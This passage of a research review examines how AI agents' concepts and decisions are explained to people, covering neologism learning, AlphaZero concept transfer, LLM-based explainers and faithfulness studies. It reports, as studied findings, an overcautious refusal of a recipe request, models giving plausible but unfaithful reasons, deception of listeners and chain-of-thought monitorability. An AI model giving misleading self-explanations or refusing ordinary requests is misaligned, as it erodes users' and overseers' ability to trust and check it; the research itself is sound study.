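Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer that the overlap grew while machines were catching up with people, and will shrink again as machines surpass them. There is some evidence for this. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%.

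Another possible explanation for this drop is that the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of a move, discard information no longer needed to choose it. Lomasov and colleagues also note that the network's strength falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Some of its unfamiliar concepts may therefore be narrow habits rather than insights that people would want to learn.

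Some concepts may therefore converge, but an explainer cannot count on this and has to deal with whatever gap exists now. Superhuman play does not prove that a machine has new concepts, because it can also come from faster calculation.

### Would a longer description do?

A more serious objection is that people often learn new things without new words, by combining words they already know. If so, researchers only need a way to translate the machine's concepts into ordinary sentences.

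Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that existing words may be able to describe any concept, and object only that the description may be long and awkward. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one each time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it is much weaker than the claim in the paper's title, that we can't understand AI with the words we have.

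A concept that people can describe with the words they have may still have no short description. Ten yes-or-no predicates distinguish 1,024 kinds of state. A concept can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts, and a long enough combination of the ten predicates can describe any of them. But a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows only about 2²⁸⁶ sequences of 20 words, so nearly all of these concepts have no description that short. However, an agent learns concepts that help with its task, and those may well have short descriptions.

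In the Overcooked kitchen, for example, an agent might respond to the situation "an onion is lying where the partner needs to put a dish". Anyone who knows the game can understand that description. If the situation came up in every game, players would probably start to say "blocked", which is quicker and combines easily with other words, but they would have understood the concept before they named it.

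Finding the right description can be harder than understanding it. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scored language models' explanations of chess moves by how well the ideas in them carried over to new positions. The models did surprisingly badly, often describing only surface features of the board. Press and Golubev then had the same models look for properties that appear after one move but not after the alternative. This nearly tripled the average score, with explanations still in ordinary language. The score is automatic, so it doesn't measure whether players understood the explanations. But the improvement suggests that a poor explanation may reflect a poor search for the concept rather than a shortage of words.

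### Would a map of the mechanism be better?

Some researchers would rather work out exactly how the network computes its output than find words for its behaviour. A complete map of its parts and their functions would explain every decision, including those we would oversimplify by using a convenient word.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that such maps can keep up with the size of modern models. They also note that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't understand the worm. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers can read and change every number in an artificial network, which biologists can't do with a worm. A stronger objection to such maps is that nobody chose their parts with a human reader in mind. The small kitchen network described earlier can already be inspected, but its weights are no use to a player.

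However, a map can help to check whether an explanation in words is true. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that models teach people their concepts through conversation, but accept that inspecting a model directly may suit high-stakes uses better, since the model might deceive its listener. A non-expert needs the word because it makes the explanation clear (Grice's maxim of Manner), but somebody else should have checked it against the mechanism to make sure it is true (his maxim of Quality).

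### Teaching a model a new word

A language model represents each word in its vocabulary, or each part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, create new words by adding an entry to this vocabulary:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing already in it can change. Add a new word and give it the embedding of an unrelated existing word, such as "single".
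2. Collect questions, each with one answer that shows the desired behaviour and one ordinary answer. After each question, add "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap.
3. Adjust only the new word's numbers until the request makes the desired answers more likely.
4. Ask the model what the word means.
5. Put the model's description in the word's place and see whether it produces the same behaviour. The researchers call this plug-in evaluation.

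The model behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the new word.

The researchers taught seven words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, using 700 questions for each word and testing it on 100 others. They scored each word by how much of the distance to the desired behaviour it covered:

gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (target score − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the target answers for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 22 would close about half the gap. Scores above 100% mean the answers went beyond the training examples.

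| Desired behaviour | First synonym | Best synonym | Long description | New word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 86% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Short answer | 36% | 58% | 110% | 105% |
| Long answer | −1% | 24% | 39% | 36% |
| Wrong answer | 13% | 24% | 127% | 103% |
| Refusal | 23% | 44% | 76% | 95% |
| Flattery | 17% | 33% | 100% | 103% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 2% | 5% | 32% | 103% |
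| Average | 25% | 39% | 83% | 92% |

The new words worked well, except the one for long answers. The synonyms, even some that look right, did much worse. For the "long answer" word, Gemma suggested "detailed", but requests for a detailed answer produced 733 words on average, compared with 778 for requests with no special instruction.

Many of the synonyms seem to come from the word that each embedding started from. The new words for flattery, wrong answers and using "like" all started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for them included "unique", "tiny" and "solitary". So when a model describes a new word, it may partly be describing the starting word.

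The 83% score for the long descriptions needs careful interpretation because it reflects the work of two models. Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction. Gemini could also have drawn on how Gemma wrote. The researchers suspect that it relied on how often Gemma used "like" rather than on anything Gemma said about the word.

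A description can also pass the plug-in test and still mislead a person, because the test only measures whether the description makes a model behave in a certain way. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, the highest figure in the table. Its instructions included replying with a random word or a string of characters and adding misspellings. Such replies are wrong, but the training examples were answers with factual or other serious errors. Someone who read the description would expect gibberish and might not notice a false statement in an ordinary-looking answer.

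A word should also work in more than one sentence, so the researchers tested five of the words in other phrasings. Words trained with a single form of request closed 101% of the gap with that request but 75% with other wordings. They closed only 52% when a request combined two new words, such as the word for flattery and the word for a single sentence. Training on varied sentences raised the 75% to 96% and the 52% to 76%.

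Training an embedding may not always be necessary. When the researchers put ten examples of a word's use in the prompt, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average, but the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro closed 86% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 96%. More capable models can apparently learn a new word in conversation, much as people do.

The biggest limitation is that all seven behaviours already have ordinary names. The experiment shows that people can give a model a new word for a concept they already have, but the argument for neologisms is mainly about concepts that people lack. One further word came closer to such a concept, since it stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, and people have no word for that. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers met this standard, compared with 28% when Gemma was given examples instead.

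Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had earlier tried to capture what Gemma rates as a good answer in a new word, "good_M". They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for "extremely good_M" ones and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not good_M" ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, Gemma refused on safety grounds. This reveals something about how Gemma scores answers, since refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. But existing words can already describe good_M fairly well, as "an answer Gemma rates highly".

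### The word "lack"

The researchers got their strangest result when they informally asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the "single sentence" word. Its answer included a made-up claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and gave synonyms such as "no", "absence" and "lack".

When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap. Gemma's recipe for a "lack" tiramisu consisted of little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini-2.5-Flash had never encountered the new word, but "lack" shortened its answers even more, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

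The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It is a mismatch in reference because two models give the word the same meaning, but a human reader does not. A person asked for "a lack answer" would probably ask what it meant. They might guess that the answer should lack something, but would have no particular reason to think of length.

Gemma's explanation of the word was false, yet "lack", one of the synonyms it offered on that basis, worked. An engineer who judged the list of synonyms by how sensible it looked would have rejected "lack". Judging the list only by its effect on models might have led the engineer to pass it on to users as an explanation.

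### AlphaZero's concepts and four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that were new to people and tried to teach people those concepts.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that plays out possible continuations. In any position, the search produces a best line of play and several worse ones. The researchers assume that the best line is usually better because it increases a useful quality, such as the activity of the pieces, or avoids increasing a harmful one. They look for that quality in the network's internal numbers.

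At each step t, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, z_t. A concept is a list of weights, v, with one weight for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v · z_t, for how strongly the concept is present. In the simplest case, the method looks for

the v with the smallest total weight (ignoring signs) such that v · z_t is higher on the best line than on the worse line at every step t

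Keeping the total small sets most of the weights to zero. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, 0.9 and 0.4 on the best line and 0.3 and 0.6 on the worse one. A weight on the first number alone would tell the two lines apart. Real layers have thousands of numbers, and the method compares the best line with several worse ones to make coincidences less likely.

Most of the concepts found this way were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable, using an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as the student. The student was the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. The researchers then compared its improvement with what it gained from training on random positions. This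 stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers measured how well they could reconstruct each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Fewer than 2 in 100 concepts survived both filters. Passing the second filter shows only that human games represent a concept less well than AlphaZero's games do, as seen through AlphaZero's own network. People may still be able to describe it.

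The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
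|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, results rose for eight, stayed level for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, but the standard error of 0.12 that the paper reports is too small. If each result changed by a whole number of puzzles, eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

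It is also unclear what the players learned. The study had no comparison group that studied other positions in between, so the players may just have got used to puzzles in which the natural move is wrong. The researchers raise this possibility, though they think players who routinely look for unobvious ideas would be less affected. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

One of the concepts is hard to name. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent into a weakening pawn move, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen a few moves later and come out ahead. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas but improved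 from zero to two out of four on this concept. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two examples have in common.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite this study for their case, and it supports their premise that a machine can have concepts that are new to people but learnable. The grandmasters learned such concepts without new words, however, so the study doesn't support the claim that learning them requires new words. A word might have helped the grandmasters discuss a concept afterwards or explain it to someone else.

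### Concepts within a learner's reach

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that a successful neologism must have "proximity", meaning that the concept it names must be new to the learner but close enough to what they already know. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best in the zone between what they can do alone and what they can do with help.

Schut and colleagues chose four world champions, who are in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, because concepts at the edge of AlphaZero's ability were more likely to be within their reach. The players were presumably not experts in AI, so the study is encouraging for people who know the task but not AI. It provides no evidence about people who don't know the task. A beginner who watched AlphaZero give up its queen could easily and wrongly conclude that giving up queens is generally a good idea. The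 researchers say that other students may need to be taught differently.

Beginners may also need different concepts. The teachability filter's student was a version of AlphaZero, so the filter favoured concepts that suit strong players. To find concepts for beginners, researchers could run the same filter with a much weaker student. Many of the concepts it selected would probably already have names, such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. The words chess beginners lack are mostly ones that other people have, so a dictionary or a teacher can supply them.

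In chess, neologisms may be largely a tool for experts, but many agents do things that people have not spent centuries discussing. A household robot or a kitchen agent may have a habit that is easy to understand once somebody points it out, and that has no name only because nobody has needed one. "Blocked" named a concept of this kind. For ordinary users, such simple concepts are probably a better place to start than the AlphaZero concepts taught to chess champions.

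People can learn from machines outside the laboratory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports, citing a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, that Go players improved after AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies. This shows that players benefited from having strong programs to study, but not which concepts they learned or whether they had words for them.

Kim and colleagues propose using a language model as a tutor. It would work out what a player already understands, introduce a concept under a new name such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles just beyond the player's current level. They are especially concerned about lay people, who could be left furthest behind. The approach would be difficult to test because each conversation would take its own course. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the result depends on the path of the conversation and is therefore hard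 to reproduce.

Giving every learner the same final test removes some of the difficulty. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a suitable design for concepts that already have names. Its participants practised chess puzzles about forks and pins with a program's recommended moves, then solved test puzzles. Some received useful explanations, some "placebic" ones, which resemble explanations but don't help, and some none. A study of neologisms could add a group that sees the same examples as the others but also learns a word for what they have in common. If that group predicted the agent's behaviour in new situations no better than the rest, the benefit would have come from the examples, not the word.

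## Agents that explain themselves in ordinary language

The explainers described so far could use only words that somebody had supplied, such as a student's concept or an engineer's predicate. Many agents now run on a language model, which starts with most of the words people use. Anyone can ask such an agent "why did you do that?" and get a fluent answer within seconds.

A language model can also explain another agent's behaviour in words. To do this it needs a description of that agent, and any error in the description can carry over into the explanation. An agent that explains its own behaviour doesn't need a separate description, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to its choice.

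### Is ordinary language enough?

Ordinary language is arguably all the shared code people need, and non-experts already know it. Language models learned words from how people use them, so a model and a listener will usually apply "full" to the same pots. A listener who doesn't know a word or lacks background knowledge can ask, which they can't do with a printed label. The model can also adapt its answer. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a language model put a robot's formal explanations into sentences and, when asked to be briefer, shortened them with little loss of meaning, according to automatic measures.

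However, this only shows that the listener understands the words as the model uses them. Suppose a translator reports that an Overcooked agent is "waiting for a dish". The player may understand the phrase as the model uses it, but the agent may be standing there out of a habit that has nothing to do with dishes. Reference can also fail, as it did with the word "lack". Fluent prose makes both problems harder to notice, because the listener understands every word.

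### Translating another agent's behaviour

*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) set out a way to explain an agent from observations alone, and *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) let users ask follow-up questions. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, developed the method further. It has three steps:

1. Train a decision tree to choose the same actions as the agent.
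2. For the state the user asks about, follow the tree from top to bottom and note each condition along the way.
3. Give these conditions to a language model as text, with a description of the task and some examples, and ask it to explain the action.

The main test was a simulated rescue in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. One version of the engineer clears rubble as soon as it finds any, while another explores every room first. Even when both would make the same move, their paths through the tree can differ, because the exploring engineer's path contains only conditions about unexplored rooms. From this, the language model can infer that the engineer is ignoring the rubble for now.

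Each step can introduce an error. The tree may copy the agent's actions without copying its reasons. The path covers only the current decision, so it often reveals little about what the agent will do after it reaches its immediate goal. The language model may add something that isn't in the path.

Zhang and colleagues found that when the exploring engineer made an ambiguous move, GPT-4's explanations identified the engineer's strategy 90% of the time if they were based on the tree. When GPT-4 instead received a list of the engineer's past states and actions, or no record of its behaviour, it never identified the strategy. It assumed that the engineer wanted to clear the rubble at once, as a sensible rescuer might.

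The researchers then asked 29 university students to predict the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with explanations based on the tree as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with explanations based on the list, and 18 times as high as with a template that put the tree's conditions into fixed sentences.

The comparison with the template is the best evidence here for using a language model as a translator, because both explanations came from the same path. But the language model also inferred the agent's intentions from the conditions, and that inference, rather than the improved wording, may be what helped.

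Participants were much worse at judging the explanations than at using them. They showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over the list-based ones, and they couldn't reliably identify false statements. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation they had liked didn't fit the agent's strategy, but argued that it could have been true of a different agent.

A language model that explains an agent's behaviour can also run experiments before it answers. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that connects a language model to a driving simulator. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, the model can check what any vehicle was doing at a given time, add or remove a vehicle, or make one act differently. The simulator returns the result as text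 and the model revises its explanation, for up to ten rounds.

The language model and the simulator need their own shared vocabulary, because the simulator represents driving as numbers for steering and acceleration. AXIS uses named manoeuvres, such as "change left" and "stop", which the model can interpret and the simulator can carry out.

In one scenario, another car cut in front of the car in question and slowed down to turn right. Working only from the record, GPT-4.1 explained that the car had moved left because the other car had "created space". With AXIS, the models could test what would have happened if the car had stayed in its lane. They found that it would have had to slow down, and correctly explained that it had changed lanes to avoid this. *Bridging the Gap* tested foils in a similar way, but the user had to suggest them.

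The experiments help only if the model runs the right ones. In scenarios where another driver behaved irrationally, the models mostly ignored this and never tested what would happen if a vehicle broke the rules. GPT-4 had made a similar mistake about the engineer by assuming that an agent does what is sensible. This is a serious weakness in an explainer, because people are especially likely to want an explanation when an agent's behaviour doesn't look sensible.

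AXIS raised the average correctness rating for all five language models tested, by 8% to 18%. Part of this gain may come from selection, because the researchers used the round with the highest ratings for AXIS, while the baseline had only one attempt. Predictions of the car's next action improved for two models and got worse for three. Another language model, Claude 3.5, gave the ratings and made the predictions, and no people took part. It often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which most people would probably not want.

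### Do a model's stated reasons match its behaviour?

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, it writes new text based on the conversation so far. It may draw on the same internal information that led to the answer, or it may produce a reason that would sound right for anyone who had given that answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the choice, and plausible if it merely sounds reasonable. A self-explanation must be faithful to satisfy Grice's maxim of Quality.

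There are several reasons to doubt agents' explanations of themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation can influence the decision. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a change of wording altered what models said about their own state, even though their functioning suggested that the state had not changed. Montese asks whether an agent that contains a language model can always be explained reliably. Explanations are also difficult to test because nobody can observe the true reasons directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have to rely on indirect measures, whose conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

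A common test hides a cue in the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Newer models follow such cues less often, so the test reveals less about them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured whether explanations help predict what a model will do next.

In one of their tasks, a model read a short description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features. They made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

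gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the explanation has removed 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 20%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, by 11% to 37%. This is the strongest evidence that self-explanations contain information about how a model decides.

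But most of that information didn't depend on self-knowledge. The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These substitutes provided between 88% and 95% of the original gain, depending on the model family. A model's own explanations were consistently better, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. Much of what looks like a model reporting its reasons may therefore be a good guess at why anyone would give that answer.

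Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The principle is easy to understand, but anyone who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the car would go straight again.

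Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested models' answers to the question "why not that one?". Small open models chose between candidates described in short profiles, for example deciding which of two films had the director who died later. Each model then named something missing from the profile of a candidate it had rejected. If that was the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence about it to the profile and asked the model to choose again. If the stated reason mattered, adding this sentence should change the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant one of about the same length.

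It did in one of the three versions of the experiment, where the odds of switching were about 3.6 times as high. The difference was not statistically significant in the versions with different models or more candidates. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

Stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the test would work for many other agents. If an Overcooked agent explains that it left the soup because it had no dish, someone can put it in the same situation with a dish and see whether it takes the soup.

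Developers may also be able to train models to explain their decisions more accurately. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for mentioning the factors that influenced its decision and leaving out those that didn't.

### What people learn from a model's reasons

Mayne and colleagues gave the explanations to other models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it.

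Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence may have risen partly because people were seeing the same question again, but it rose far more than their accuracy justified.

The participants' comments suggest that explanations worked best when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, and didn't help when the new question changed a condition they hadn't addressed. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

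Hong and Roth also had a language model make the same predictions. It agreed with the participants only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a good reason not to assume that the results of Mayne and colleagues, or of the AXIS study, would be the same with human readers.

In another study with people, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged answers they couldn't check themselves. Reasoning text and explanations written after the answer each made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right.

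### Can people follow the reasoning text?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, so it might seem a better guide than an explanation written afterwards. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two qualities that such text needs: legibility (a person can follow it) and coverage (it contains all the reasoning the model needed). For example, reasoning in a language the reader doesn't know could have full coverage but no legibility.

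Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influence later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on school maths problems. If deleting a sentence changed the meaning of a later one, they counted the later sentence as dependent on it.

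Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered 50 questions. They saw a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and had to pick the one whose deletion would change the target. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Participants with a scientific background or experience of reasoning text did no better. At least half of the participants agreed on an answer to 25 of the questions, but that answer was correct for only 40% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.)

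The study shows that people can't predict how deleting a sentence will change what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that gives this distance, but deleting it changed nothing because the problem also gives the distance. The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model started the calculation differently. A reader could therefore understand how the model worked out the total and still answer the question wrong.

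Raw reasoning text is also tiring to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate different kinds of reasoning text, with 25 people seeing each kind. The text from DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.46 out of 5 for being easy to follow, while summaries of it scored 4.54. For having no major gaps, the full text scored 3.33 and the summaries 4.54. A summary of under 100 words must leave out most of a long text, so the ratings for gaps must reflect how complete the reasoning felt to participants rather than how complete it was.

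*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) found, in a study of 50 people, that simpler step-by-step text helped participants find errors more than the format they preferred did.

A model's reasoning may not become easier to follow as the model improves. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) gave weaker models incomplete reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how well the weaker models could finish the tasks. Reasoning from the best-performing models helped least. People may struggle with different things than a weaker model does, but a text that skips steps is likely to be hard for both.

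### Explaining in conversation

People in most of these studies could not ask questions when they were confused. Conversation should help, especially if the explainer also checks what the listener knows. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, using Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. The model explained the board game Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle to online participants for up to 15 minutes. In one version, the researchers instructed it only to act as the explainer. In the other, they also instructed it to find out what the listener didn't know and adapt its explanations, which is the explainer's part in co-construction.

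With the longer instructions, the model did check more. It asked more often what people already knew and whether they had understood, and its replies were shorter. Participants wrote more messages and rated it as more responsive to them. But the 277 people whose results the researchers analysed did about equally well on the final tests with either version:

| | Basic instructions | Instructions to check and adapt |
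|---|---|---|
| Comprehension test | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Test of applying the knowledge | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Rating of the model's responsiveness (out of 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The model seems to have been better at asking questions than at using the answers. In 14 of the conversations with the longer instructions, participants indicated that they hadn't understood. The model's explanations then became simpler for black holes and sleep but 38% more complex for Quarto, by a standard readability measure. These figures are only a rough guide because there were so few conversations.

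It is also unclear how much anyone learned. With both versions, participants' ratings of their own understanding rose by 1.3 points out of 5. But the researchers gave the tests only after the conversation, because an earlier test might have taught people some of the answers. People who explained more of the topic themselves scored slightly higher. Explaining may have helped them learn, or people who understood the topic may just have had more to explain.

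A later system produced a clearer improvement. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a conversational guide to two standard kinds of explanation of an AI system's predictions. One shows how much each input contributed to a prediction, and the other how the prediction would change if one input were different. People answered questions about what an explanation showed and what they could not learn from it, and they were more accurate with the guide than without it. The guide also did better than a simpler version that only disclosed what the explanation covered, by 14.5% for one kind of explanation and 22.7% for the other.

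Llama had to teach a whole topic to someone whose knowledge it could only guess at. The guide's task was easier because it covered one explanation at a time and its designers knew what kind of misreading to expect. An explainer for Overcooked could similarly warn players about misleading labels such as "start cooking".
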